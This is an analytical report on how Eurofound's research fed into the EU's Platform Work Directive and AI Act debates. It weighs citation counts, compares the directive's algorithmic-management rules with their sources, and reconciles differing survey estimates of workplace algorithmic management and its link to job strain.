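# Eurofound Evidence in the EU Debates on the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act

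## What Eurofound is and how its research reaches EU lawmakers

The European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions (Eurofound) is a research agency of the European Union. Founded in 1975, it is one of the EU's oldest agencies. Its roughly 100 staff, based in Dublin, survey workers and companies across Europe and publish comparative studies of working conditions, employment, quality of life and relations between employers and unions. Between 2021 and 2024, the EU made two laws that directly concern its field, a directive on platform work and a general law on artificial intelligence. People cited Eurofound in the debates over both laws, some at length and some in passing, and it is not immediately clear how much those citations mattered.

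### Mandate and governance

Eurofound works under Regulation (EU) 2019/127, which replaced its founding regulation of 1975. Under Article 1, its objective is to support the EU institutions, the member states and the social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) in shaping and carrying out policy on living and working conditions. It supplies knowledge and evidence, including "research-based conclusions", so it may tell policymakers what it thinks follows from its data. It cannot propose, amend or vote on laws. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, decide on them.

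Eurofound is governed by a Management Board of 85 people. Under *Chapter II Organisation of Eurofound*, each of the 27 member states has three members, representing the government, employers and employees. The Commission has three more, and the Parliament appoints a non-voting independent expert. The board adopts the budget and approves the work programme, as the Council of the European Union set out in the recitals of the 2019 regulation. Employers and unions therefore help decide what Eurofound studies. Nearly all of Eurofound's funding comes from the EU budget. Its *Annual Accounts Financial Year 2025* (2026) reports a subsidy of €25.4 million and staff costs of €16.8 million.

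The board's make-up affects how people receive the research. An employers' federation that dislikes a Eurofound finding cannot easily dismiss it as union research, because employers had a vote on the programme behind it. *Evaluation of EU Agencies* (2024), a European Commission staff review of Eurofound and three sister agencies over 2017–2022, credits the representation of governments, employers and unions with making the work more credible to its users. But these three groups and the Commission also write many of the documents that later cite Eurofound, which makes it harder to measure Eurofound's reach by citations.

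### The terms and the two laws

Platform work is paid work that an online platform organises by connecting clients with people who do the tasks. Drivers and food couriers are the most familiar examples, but the term also covers people who translate, design or label data from home. Platforms seldom employ supervisors and instead rely on algorithmic management, the use of software to carry out, fully or partly, a manager's tasks, such as allocating, scheduling, monitoring and evaluating work. Warehouses and offices also use such software, which is why the subject comes up in both laws.

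Misclassification means treating someone as self-employed when their relationship with the platform is really that of an employee. Employees can usually claim paid leave, limits on working hours and a minimum wage where one exists, while self-employed people mostly cannot. Algorithmic management can also affect how a worker is classified. If an app sets the price of a ride and cuts off drivers who refuse too many, a court may well treat this as evidence that the platform is acting as an employer.

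The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, requires member states to presume an employment relationship when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also restricts how platforms may use automated systems to monitor people and make decisions about them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

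The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers artificial intelligence in general, well beyond its use at work. It bans a few uses and allows high-risk systems only if their providers and users meet set obligations. Many systems for hiring and managing workers are classed as high-risk.

### Where evidence enters an EU law

Research can enter EU lawmaking at several stages. In social policy, the EU treaty requires the Commission to consult employers and unions twice before it makes a proposal, first on the possible direction of EU action and then on the proposal's content. On platform work, the Commission held these consultations in February and June 2021, and its staff wrote a long analytical document for the second. Before a major proposal, staff also prepare an impact assessment, which sets out the problem, the options and their expected effects. The Commission often pays a contractor for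 a study to support this assessment, so a Eurofound finding may reach officials through an annex to that study. Eurofound's *Consolidated annual activity report 2021* (2022) lists the annexes of the supporting study on platform work among the documents that cited the agency's industrial relations research.

The Commission based the AI Act on the treaty's articles on the internal market and data protection, so it had no duty to hold the two rounds of consultation with employers and unions. Eurofound, as an agency that studies work, therefore lacked its most natural opportunity to contribute research.

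After the Commission proposes a law, a committee of the Parliament hears experts and votes on amendments drafted by a lead member, the rapporteur. Eurofound contributed to a hearing of the Employment and Social Affairs Committee on artificial intelligence and the labour market on 25 May 2021, about a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In the Council, national officials work through the text under the member state that holds the rotating presidency, and Eurofound supplies presidencies with background papers and steering notes. For 2024, the year in which both laws passed, Eurofound lists social protection, safety at work, the Child Guarantee, disability, youth integration and labour shortages as areas of this work, but not platform work or AI.

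Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council then bargain over a common text, with the Commission taking part. The meetings are closed and leave little record of the sources used. A statistic that helped justify the proposal may have little to do with the final wording, so it makes sense to distinguish evidence for a law from evidence for a particular clause.

Most of the research that reaches lawmakers through these routes had already been published. Eurofound reserves capacity for requests from policymakers, but in 2021, while the Commission was preparing its platform work proposal, it received only one, which concerned access to essential services. Eurofound explains that references in policy documents usually come from outputs that people got from its website some time earlier. Its staff also met lawmakers in person or online. They recorded 360 contributions to policy events and meetings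 that year, 172 of them at the request of the organisations Eurofound treats as priorities. These conversations may matter more than a citation, but they are much harder to trace.

### How Eurofound counts its citations

Eurofound keeps a database of EU-level documents that refer to its research and reports the total each year as one of its performance indicators. For 2021 it registered 206 documents and classed 152 of them, or 74%, as "key".

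The definition of a "key" document is inconsistent. In the executive summary of the 2021 report, a document qualifies if it starts a policymaking process, or if it is a consultative or advisory report that makes comprehensive use of Eurofound's knowledge. In the chapter on indicators, any advisory document qualifies, and comprehensive use is a separate ground. Eurofound's *Consolidated annual activity report 2023* (2024) also uses the looser wording, under which an advisory opinion with a single footnote to Eurofound can count as key.

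| Year | Key documents | All EU-level documents | Key share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 81 | 272 | 30% |
| 2019 | 52 | 185 | 28% |
| 2020 | 95 | 274 | 35% |
| 2021 | 152 | 206 | 74% |

The 2021 jump in key documents may partly reflect changes in how Eurofound collected documents. That year it stopped collecting them from outside a fixed group: the Commission, the Council, the Parliament, the two EU advisory committees for civil society and the regions, the EU social partners, and official advisory bodies. The narrower search explains why the total fell by a quarter, but not why the number of key documents rose by 60%. In the main text Eurofound presents the rise as much better performance, but in an annex it attributes the better recording of key documents to new software for extracting documents. Real demand may have grown too, with the pandemic and several social policy proposals on the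 agenda, but nobody can separate the two effects from these figures. The later counts, 163 in 2022 and 166 in 2023, are close to the 2021 level, as one would expect if much of the jump came from a one-off change in counting.

The 2018 report *Employment and working conditions of selected types of platform work* had 13 citations in key documents in 2021, more than any other Eurofound publication except two on the pandemic and one on telework. *Employee monitoring and surveillance*, the 2020 report closest to algorithmic management, had 3. Readers downloaded the two in similar numbers, 1,154 times for the older report and 955 for the newer, so the gap in citations probably does not reflect a lack of interest. The monitoring report had been out for a much shorter time. The platform work consultation and proposal also came in 2021, so people in Brussels were writing many documents for which a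 study of platform work was the obvious source.

The annex's citation counts contain small inconsistencies, so differences of one or two citations call for some caution. For example, the annex lists the 2019 policy brief *Platform work: Maximising the potential while safeguarding standards?* twice, once with 4 citations and once with 3.

### What a citation count can show

The documents that Eurofound calls "key" often come from EU lawmakers, but some come from organisations that do not make law. Those it highlights for 2021 include the Commission's proposal for the platform work directive and the Parliament's resolution on the rights of platform workers. Its examples of key documents also include a report on young workers by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC); a paper by the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), the confederation's research centre; a position on telework from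 the white-collar union body Eurocadres; and a report on gender equality in leadership from CEC European Managers. Some of these organisations also have close ties to Eurofound. For example, an ETUC official became coordinator of the workers' group on its board in November 2021.

Counting such papers can be justified because the treaty gives unions and employers a formal say in social legislation, and a union that bases its consultation reply on Eurofound's data brings those data into the process. But this differs from a Commission official relying on the data, and the total of 152 counts both together.

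The count also gives every document the same weight. An impact assessment that bases its account of misclassification on a Eurofound survey would add one to the total, and so would an opinion on another subject that mentions Eurofound once in a list of sources. A citation also does not show whether the writer needed the finding to reach a conclusion or looked for support afterwards. The only remedy is to read how each document uses the research. Adding up the key documents listed under Eurofound's six research activities does not help either. The sum is 194, more than the overall 152, because one document can count under several activities. The Council's conclusions on artificial intelligence and gender equality, for instance, appear under two.

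Eurofound calls the count an indicator of results and does not claim that it measures influence. It sets no target for the count and has no indicator for effects on policy. A diagram of its programme runs from inputs to policy impacts and includes an "accountability ceiling".

### The Commission's evaluation

The Commission evaluates Eurofound every five years, and its 2024 review is the closest there is to an outside assessment of the agency's influence. Commission staff found that Eurofound contributed directly to EU policymaking and that use of its work had increased significantly. However, their evidence for the increase was a higher number of references in key documents, which Eurofound counts itself. They listed as a limitation that two of the other agencies had changed their indicators during the period, making some trends hard to interpret. They gave no such warning about Eurofound,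 although it changed its method in 2021, during the same period.

The evaluation also drew on interviews, case studies and a survey. Of the 65 Eurofound stakeholders who answered the survey, 90% rated the quality of its research as very or rather high, and 49% said they used its information or services frequently. This is good evidence of Eurofound's reputation among people who already know the agency, but little evidence of its influence on any particular law.

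The evaluators knew that the indicators were weak. The Commission reviewed EU-OSHA, the EU agency for safety and health at work, alongside Eurofound. EU-OSHA's *Performance monitoring framework* reproduces the evaluators' recommendation that all four agencies "significantly improve their monitoring systems" and find meaningful indicators of results. Eurofound's *Performance monitoring and evaluation* page presents the favourable findings and refers readers to action plans for the recommendations.

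The European Commission gave Eurofound more credit on platform work than on most subjects. Its staff wrote that Eurofound's contribution "has underpinned the proposed Directive". The Commission drafted that proposal, so its account of the research it used deserves some weight. But it also funds Eurofound, has three seats on its board and has an interest in presenting its own proposal as well founded. Its contractors for the study behind the evaluation were the consultancies Ecorys and PPMI, and PPMI had earlier worked on the supporting study for the platform work proposal.

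For minimum wages, the evaluators had a full case study and could point to national bodies that use Eurofound's data, such as the Irish Low Pay Commission. They support their sentence on platform work with a single link, and do not specify whether Eurofound supplied the definition of the problem, the estimates of its size or a few footnotes.

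## Parliament's work and the directive's rules on algorithmic management

The European Parliament called for a law on platform work about three months before the Commission proposed one. It adopted its resolution, *Fair working conditions, rights and social protection for platform workers*, on 16 September 2021 by 524 votes to 39, with 124 abstentions. Eurofound lists the resolution among the key documents that cite its research. Parliament gave separate sources for many of its claims, so readers can check which of those came from Eurofound.

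### What Parliament took from Eurofound

Parliament names Eurofound in five places. Four are in the opening list of texts to which it "had regard": the 2018 report on selected types of platform work, the 2019 policy brief, a 2020 report on future scenarios called *Back to the future*, and Eurofound's online database on the platform economy. The list has more than fifty entries, most of them laws, earlier resolutions and official papers, and none is tied to a particular claim.

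The fifth is in recital L, one of the lettered reasons that precede Parliament's demands. Parliament cites the 2018 report there for the finding that on-location work, such as deliveries, passenger transport and household services, was the most widespread kind of platform work in selected member states in 2017. This finding helps to show that platform work is varied, but it has little to do with how platforms use algorithms.

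Parliament took most of its other facts from sources other than Eurofound. Its figures on platform revenues came from the International Labour Organization (ILO). The Commission's Joint Research Centre provided the estimates that 11% of the EU workforce had ever done platform work and that it was the main job for 1.4%. Parliament also cited court rulings on misclassification. Evelyn Regner, a member of the Parliament, had listed judgments from Spain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy in an amendment, which Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyn REGNER related to 2019/2186(INI)* reproduces.

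In recital Y of its resolution, Parliament lists the risks of algorithmic management as opaque decisions, surveillance, discrimination, and harm to privacy and health. It cites an explainer on workplace monitoring by Data & Society, an American research institute, and the 2020 Gender Equality Index of the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE). It uses the index to support the claim that women, minorities and disabled people face more biased ratings. Eurofound had published *Employee monitoring and surveillance* the year before the resolution, but Parliament did not mention it.

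Chance may have played a part in this. Another member, Kim van Sparrentak, proposed adding both the Data & Society reports and the EIGE index in March 2021, according to Parltrack's *42 Amendments of Kim VAN SPARRENTAK related to 2019/2186(INI)*. Regner proposed adding Eurofound's database on the same day. If another member had proposed adding the monitoring report, it might well have ended up in the list too.

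Parliament's demands on algorithms, in paragraphs 24 and 25 of the resolution, are not based on any study. Parliament wanted platforms to explain how they allocate tasks, set prices, rate people and deactivate accounts, and wanted workers to be able to contest the results. It referred to the right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and to the EU directive on trade secrets. Some members had wanted platforms and workers to manage algorithms jointly, but the majority rejected this idea. Sylvie Brunet, who drafted the resolution, welcomed the rejection and told Agence Europe that "these algorithms are the DNA of these platforms" (*Digital platforms MEPs call for legislative initiative*).

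Eurofound's director also presented early findings on platform work directly to EU employment ministers in 2018, as the agency reported in *Platform work and employment conditions*. Eurofound later contributed to the employment committee's hearing on AI, two months before the committee tabled its report on platform workers. The hearing was on a different subject, so it is only weak evidence that Eurofound shaped the resolution.

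### From the proposal to the final text

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* (2021) lists Eurofound's report *Employment and working conditions of selected types of platform work* (de Groen, Kilhoffer and colleagues, 2018) among four outside reports used in addition to the studies the Commission had commissioned. The two groups of evidence overlap, because three of the Eurofound report's four authors worked at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that also wrote two of the commissioned studies.

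The Commission relied more visibly on case law when it dealt with algorithms. It had a review of national court rulings on algorithmic management from the European Centre of Expertise, a network of labour law specialists. The Commission wrote that these cases showed how hard it was for platform workers to use their GDPR rights, partly because courts struggled to decide which algorithmic decisions affected a worker "significantly". It also noted that the GDPR gives rights to individuals but does little for workers' representatives or labour inspectors. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, commented on a draft, and staff then added an explanation of why algorithmic management matters especially on platforms.

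Unions and employers' organisations both accepted the Commission's account of the challenges but disagreed about the remedy. The unions wanted new rights on algorithmic management. Employers wanted national action on working conditions and, for algorithms, better enforcement of existing and upcoming laws. More research on working conditions, from Eurofound or anyone else, would therefore probably not have settled the disagreement. The Commission also met platform operators and representatives of platform workers in September 2021.

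The Commission told Parliament in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on fair working conditions* that the proposal already met the resolution's recommendations. But it rejected one request, that workers be able to take their ratings from one platform to another. It replied that ensuring data portability went beyond a labour law and suggested voluntary codes of conduct instead. Parliament and the Council later added a right to portable data, including ratings and reviews, to the law.

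Eurofound published its own view in 2022 in *Regulating platform work in Europe*, a post on its news site in which Dragoș Adăscăliței called the proposed directive "a progressive proposal that goes beyond other initiatives". California's Assembly Bill 5, by comparison, covered only employment status, not algorithms or collective bargaining. Under the Commission's proposal, a platform that met two of five criteria would be presumed to be an employer, but Adăscăliței doubted whether these criteria would stay useful as platforms changed. He also asked whether the directive could deal with platforms that outsource or subcontract the work.

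Adăscăliței was more sceptical of the draft report that Parliament published in May 2022. The draft had eleven criteria but moved them into the non-binding recitals. In Adăscăliței's reading, the presumption would then apply automatically to all platform workers, including the genuinely self-employed. The draft also required platforms to assess the impact of algorithmic systems and consult workers before introducing them. Adăscăliței asked how meaningful bargaining could take place over complex, constantly changing systems, and whether online platforms could manage it.

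The final text resolves some of these questions. Negotiators dropped the list of criteria and left the test of direction and control to national law and practice. They also added an article on intermediaries, which requires that people working through a subcontractor have the same protection as those working directly for the platform. This fits Adăscăliței's concern about subcontracting, but there is no evidence that the post influenced it, and others could easily have noticed the same gap.

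Parliament's employment committee adopted Elisabetta Gualmini's report on the proposal in December 2022, according to WageIndicator's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2024). It is not established how far that report, or the papers of Parliament's research service on the proposal, drew on Eurofound. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Platform Work Directive including data protection for workers*, the full Parliament approved the start of negotiations on 2 February 2023 and the Council agreed its position that June. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 13 December 2023 and a new one on 8 February 2024. Employment ministers accepted the compromise on 11 March, according to the Council's *Proposal for a Directive on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024). Parliament voted for it on 24 April, and the Council completed the adoption in October.

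### The rules and the evidence for them

Articles 7 to 15 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) form its chapter on algorithmic management. The directive has two legal bases in the EU treaty, which largely determine who benefits from each rule. Rules based on the treaty article on working conditions protect only people in an employment relationship, while those based on the data protection article protect anyone whose personal data a platform processes, including self-employed people.

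| Rule | Covers the self-employed? | Existing EU law it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data processing (Art. 7) | Yes | GDPR, Articles 5, 6 and 9 |
| Data protection assessment (Art. 8) | Yes | GDPR, Article 35 |
| Transparency (Art. 9) | Yes | GDPR rights to information and portability |
| Human oversight (Art. 10) | Yes | GDPR rules on automated decisions |
| Human review (Art. 11) | Yes, except "business users" | GDPR rules on automated decisions |
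| Safety and health (Art. 12) | No | Directive 89/391/EEC |
| Information and consultation (Arts. 13–14) | No | Directive 2002/14/EC |

The directive never names Eurofound, but its footnotes cite only laws, court judgments and official documents, so the omission says little about what the drafters had read. It is more useful to ask whether Eurofound had documented the problem behind each rule.

Article 7 forbids platforms from using automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not use them to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action, or to infer traits such as ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation. The ban applies from the start of recruitment, even if the person consents, because the drafters reasoned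 that people who depend on a platform for work are rarely free to refuse.

The Commission's version had a shorter list of bans but a broader rule against any processing of workers' data that was not "strictly necessary" for the contract. The final article drops that test but adds the bans on prediction and inference, and one on identifying people by comparing their biometric data with a database. A platform may still check a courier's face against that courier's own stored photo where data protection law permits it. The article therefore only partly meets Parliament's 2021 request for identity checks without compulsory biometrics.

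Neither Parliament nor the Commission named Eurofound's 2020 monitoring report among its studies. The GDPR is a much better documented source of the rules, since the drafters cite its articles and explain how the directive adds to them.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess the impact of data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 8 of the directive, algorithmic management on platforms always counts as such processing. Platforms must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the finished assessment to workers' representatives. The 2021 proposal had no such article. Parliament's 2022 draft had called for impact assessments, and Article 8 partly meets that demand by extending the GDPR duty.

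The directive's transparency rules require platforms to tell the people who work through them which automated systems they use, what data these collect and why. For systems that make or support decisions, platforms must also disclose the main parameters, their relative importance, and the grounds on which the platform may suspend an account or refuse payment. People must get a concise version of this information by their first working day and can ask for the details. Workers' representatives get the full version automatically, whereas under the Commission's proposal they would have had to request it. The rules now also cover job applicants.

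The final text also partly addresses the problem with "significant" decisions. It keeps that word in its definition of an automated decision-making system, but it also requires platforms to disclose the categories of decision taken or supported by any automated system that affects people "in any manner". The court cases are therefore directly relevant to the wording of this rule, while Eurofound's 2018 report is much less so. Eurofound's summary describes a study of working environment, autonomy, employment status, social protection, earnings and taxation, based on interviews with people in three types of platform work.

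The directive's rules on human oversight require platforms to evaluate how individual automated decisions affect people at least every two years, and to involve workers' representatives. The Commission had proposed regular evaluation without a fixed interval. The staff responsible for oversight must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for using it. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.

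Article 10 also requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Unlike the GDPR's right against purely automated decisions, this requirement has no exceptions. Article 10 does not specify how closely the person must examine the case, so a platform might try to comply by having an employee approve long lists of deactivations. Parliament based its 2021 call for human oversight on the GDPR, and data protection law is the clearest source of this requirement as well.

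Under the directive, anyone subject to a decision that an automated system takes or supports can ask for an explanation and talk to a contact person. For the most serious decisions, including account suspensions and refusals to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. People can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The deadline for correction is two weeks from the decision itself, so a worker who requests a review after ten days could receive a timely reply after that deadline has passed.

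Self-employed people who count as business users under a 2019 regulation on online platforms do not have this right to review and have to rely on that regulation's complaint procedures instead.

The directive requires platforms to evaluate whether their automated systems could cause accidents, psychosocial harm or ergonomic problems, and bars them from using these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. Most of this wording came from the Commission's proposal. Negotiators added a duty to take preventive measures, including reporting channels, against dangers such as violence and harassment. Parliament had asked for this in 2021, citing EIGE on the risk of sexual harassment for women who drive, clean or provide care through platforms.

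Recital 50 of the directive says that algorithmic direction and discipline "intensify work effort" and are likely to increase stress, but it gives no source. Eurofound's 2018 research comes closest to the directive's rules on this point, because de Groen and colleagues asked platform workers about their physical and social environment. However, their general description of working conditions does not establish that algorithms cause these effects.

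Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, and platforms with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one if the cost is proportionate. This partly answers Adăscăliței's question about how workers could bargain over complex software, but an expert is of little help where workers have no representatives. Article 14 then requires platforms only to inform the workers directly. Article 15 lets representatives of self-employed people use some of the information and review rights, but only in matters of personal data protection.

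Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 where personal data are concerned, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest limit. Most of the chapter therefore in effect extends the GDPR to platform work. Eurofound's research on platform workers helps to explain why lawmakers thought platform work needed attention, but these articles draw more directly on data protection rules and the court cases.

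### Transposition

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Once they have done so, they must immediately inform the Commission and send it the text of their main measures. The presumption of employment applies only from that date, including for contracts that began earlier. States may let employers and unions agree different arrangements on safety and consultation, as long as those arrangements respect the overall protection of platform workers.

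The Commission must review how the directive works by 2 December 2029. By then it may have better data than lawmakers had in 2021, when Parliament complained about the lack of up-to-date figures on platform work across Europe. Article 17 requires platforms to report how many people work through them and under what status. On request, platforms must also report the average hours and income of people who work through them regularly. These reports go to national authorities and representatives of platform workers, but the directive does not require anyone to pass them on to Eurofound.

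## Workplace AI: the AI Act's employment category and the call for a wider law

The Platform Work Directive protects a courier whose app assigns deliveries, but not a warehouse employee whose handheld scanner assigns parcels to pick. The AI Act can cover both if the software meets the Act's definition of AI. By the end of 2025 Parliament wanted a law covering every workplace, and two of the figures it used came from Eurofound's survey of workers.

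### Hiring and management under the AI Act

Point 4 of Annex III of the AI Act lists the employment uses that make an AI system high-risk. It covers systems for recruiting and selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems intended for making decisions on terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour.

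Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so most software that scores individual workers remains high-risk.

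An employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using it at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Workers can ask for an explanation if the system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them. But the Act does not oblige employers to consult anyone. Its requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights mostly does not apply to private employers, as De Micheli, Dente and colleagues noted in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study for Parliament's research service.

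These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, expected they might start later because the Commission had proposed changes in its Digital Omnibus package. The 2026 amendments moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

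No citation of Eurofound research has been established in the AI Act's impact assessment, SWD(2021) 84, or in Parliament's papers on the Act. The impact assessment is where one would expect to find any Eurofound research behind the employment category. Eurofound contributed to the May 2021 hearing on AI, but this was after the Commission's proposal, so it cannot explain the category.

### Parliament's request

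In its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Members adopted it by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work*. The EU treaty allows such requests, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons.

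Parliament took its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive. Under its recommendations, employers would have to tell workers which systems they use, what data these collect and which decisions they support. New systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time would automatically require consultation. Employers could not process data on workers' emotions or, with narrow exceptions, their private communications. People would have to oversee all decisions that the systems take or support. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management* reported that the committee's June 2025 draft also covered self-employed people without staff. The final recommendations refer only to workers and employers.

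Parliament's opening list of sources includes a study commissioned by the Commission, an employer survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the study by De Micheli and colleagues, but does not include Eurofound. The agency's evidence appears in recital M, which says that "a computer programme" monitors the performance of 26.5% of EU workers and that a computer system allocates tasks to 27.4%. The footnote cites the "European Working Conditions Survey 2024" without naming Eurofound.

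Parliament also used Eurofound's work indirectly. De Micheli and colleagues thank the agency for early access to the survey data, base their main estimate on that data, and cite the agency's earlier research on algorithmic management throughout. Eurofound therefore contributed more to the resolution than the list of sources shows.

### Different figures from the same survey

For Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025), interviewers spoke face to face with 36,644 people in 35 countries between February and November 2024. The survey covers people aged 16 to 74 who had worked for pay or profit for at least an hour in the previous week, including the self-employed. In three questions on algorithmic management, interviewers asked whether a computer program monitors respondents' performance, allocates their tasks or determines when they work.

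Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, published on 29 October 2026, gives much lower figures than Parliament did. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which reported the survey's first findings, also gave much lower figures.

| Publication | People counted | Monitored | Tasks allocated | Hours determined | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofound's first findings | Workers | 17% | 16% | 10% | 26% |
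| Study for Parliament | Workers | – | – | – | 42.3% |
| Parliament's resolution | Workers | 26.5% | 27.4% | – | – |
| Eurofound's October 2026 report | Employees | 19% | 18% | 10% | – |

Eurofound's figure probably rose from 17% to 19% because the October report leaves out self-employed people, who are less likely to have software managing them. This difference in population doesn't explain Parliament's figure for monitoring, which is 7.5 percentage points above Eurofound's 19%.

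Mistakes in the country weights probably don't explain a gap this large either. The survey has roughly the same number of interviews in most countries, so an EU average has to give more weight to large countries. But even without weighting, the 27 national figures in the study for Parliament average 43.7%, close to its EU figure of 42.3%.

Parliament's figures are most likely higher than Eurofound's because the answers were grouped differently. Eurofound counts respondents who say that a program does these things to a large extent or to some extent, according to its first findings and *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026). Respondents could evidently give a weaker answer too. If Parliament's figures include everyone who reported even a little monitoring or task allocation, they would be higher.

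In the study for Parliament, 42.3% of workers are subject to at least one of the three functions, which supports this explanation. Eurofound's first figures for the functions, 17%, 16% and 10%, add up to 43%, so with its cut-off the combined share could reach 42.3% only if almost nobody was subject to two functions at once. That is implausible, because monitoring and task allocation are concentrated in the same sectors and occupations. Eurofound's closest equivalent to the combined share is the 26% of respondents who said that a computer program decides some elements of their work. Parliament's two figures and the study's total are all about 1.6 to 1.7 times the corresponding figures in Eurofound's first findings, as one might expect if all three were based on the same looser cut-off.

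This remains an inference. The footnote names only the survey, and it is unclear who calculated the 26.5% and 27.4%. The early data may also have differed from the final version. De Micheli and colleagues describe a survey targeting around 50,000 interviews, well above the final number. Eurofound released its lower figures while the Commission was still preparing its Quality Jobs Roadmap, so the figures may have been available before Parliament voted.

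### What other surveys measure

Parliament acknowledged that estimates range from a quarter to 80% of companies in the EU. The lower figure comes from the Commission's study, carried out by the Lithuanian firm Visionary Analytics (Euronews, 2025). The higher figure is close to the OECD's result. The surveys differ in their respondents and in what they counted.

| Survey | Respondents | What counts | Share |
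|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer 2024 | Workers in 27 countries | Digital tools for six management functions at their workplace | 51.3% |
| EU-OSHA's enterprise survey 2024 | Workplaces with at least 5 staff | Automatic allocation of work or monitoring of workers | 14.5% |
| OECD survey 2024 | Managers in firms with at least 20 staff, in four EU countries | At least one of 15 types of software | 79% |
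| Joint Research Centre survey 2024–2025 | Workers in 27 countries | Algorithmic management of their work | About 25% |

The figures of 14.5% of workplaces and 42.3% of workers are compatible, partly because a survey of workplaces counts a workplace once even if it employs a thousand people. But this cannot explain why 16.5% of German companies use algorithmic management in EU-OSHA's survey and 78% do in the OECD's. De Micheli and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to the OECD's broader question, which covered software that partially or fully automates a manager's tasks. The OECD also left out the smallest firms.

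Parliament was less careful with the OECD's results. It wrote that 35% of "European companies" use algorithmic management to evaluate workers, but the only EU countries in the OECD's survey were France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

*Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), counts any use of programmed procedures to coordinate labour in an organisation as algorithmic management. In the JRC's survey of over 70,000 workers, 37% had their hours tracked and 36% their entry and exit, Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reported. These shares are far above Eurofound's 19% for performance monitoring, but the questions differ, since an electronic time clock records when someone arrives, not how well they work. The JRC's *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025) therefore treats digital monitoring and algorithmic management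 as separate subjects.

The surveys also differ on where the practice is most common. Denmark has the highest share of exposed workers in the Eurofound data, 70.1%, but is below the EU average in the Eurobarometer. The study for Parliament names Greece as the country with the lowest share, 27.2%, although its table puts Portugal slightly lower, at 26.8%. Parliament complained that a lack of detailed data on who is subject to which systems was holding back evidence-based policy.

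### Monitoring, scheduling and strain

Eurofound's October 2026 report gives more detailed evidence on what algorithmic management may mean for employees. Its researchers compared employees who report each of the three functions with those who do not. The comparison covered job demands, such as workload and time pressure, and job resources, such as autonomy and support. An employee experiences "job strain" when demands exceed resources.

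Employees under algorithmic management reported higher demands of almost every kind. The differences were largest for work intensity, time pressure and emotional demands. Results for resources were mixed. The functions also differed from each other:

| Function | Association with job strain | In jobs that are already strained |
|---|---|---|
| Performance monitoring | Among the strongest | More exhaustion and work–family conflict, less engagement |
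| Scheduling | Among the strongest | Marginally significant easing of the effects |
| Task allocation | Weakest | No clear difference |

The combination of monitoring and strain was worse than the sum of their separate associations, though Eurofound describes this extra effect as small. Employees with automated schedules are more likely to have strained jobs, but among people with strained jobs, those with automated schedules do slightly better. This second result is weak and could easily disappear in another sample. Task allocation had the strongest link with changes in the job itself, such as new tasks, lost tasks and more contact with colleagues.

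De Micheli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared workers in the same country, sector and occupation, controlling for age, education, firm size and type of contract. Exposed workers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to be stressed, compared with a rate of 23.9% among all workers. They were also 6.3 points less likely to be able to take an hour off when needed. Autonomy, which critics of algorithmic management often mention, differed only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

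None of this shows that the software caused the strain. Employers may install monitoring where work is already intense, such as in call centres with high targets, and comparing workers within broad occupations does not fully remove such differences. The same people reported their exposure and their stress, so someone unhappy at work may be more likely to notice or mention monitoring. With a single survey round, there are also no data on what these employees' jobs were like before the software arrived. Following the same workers as their employers introduce a system would provide much better evidence.

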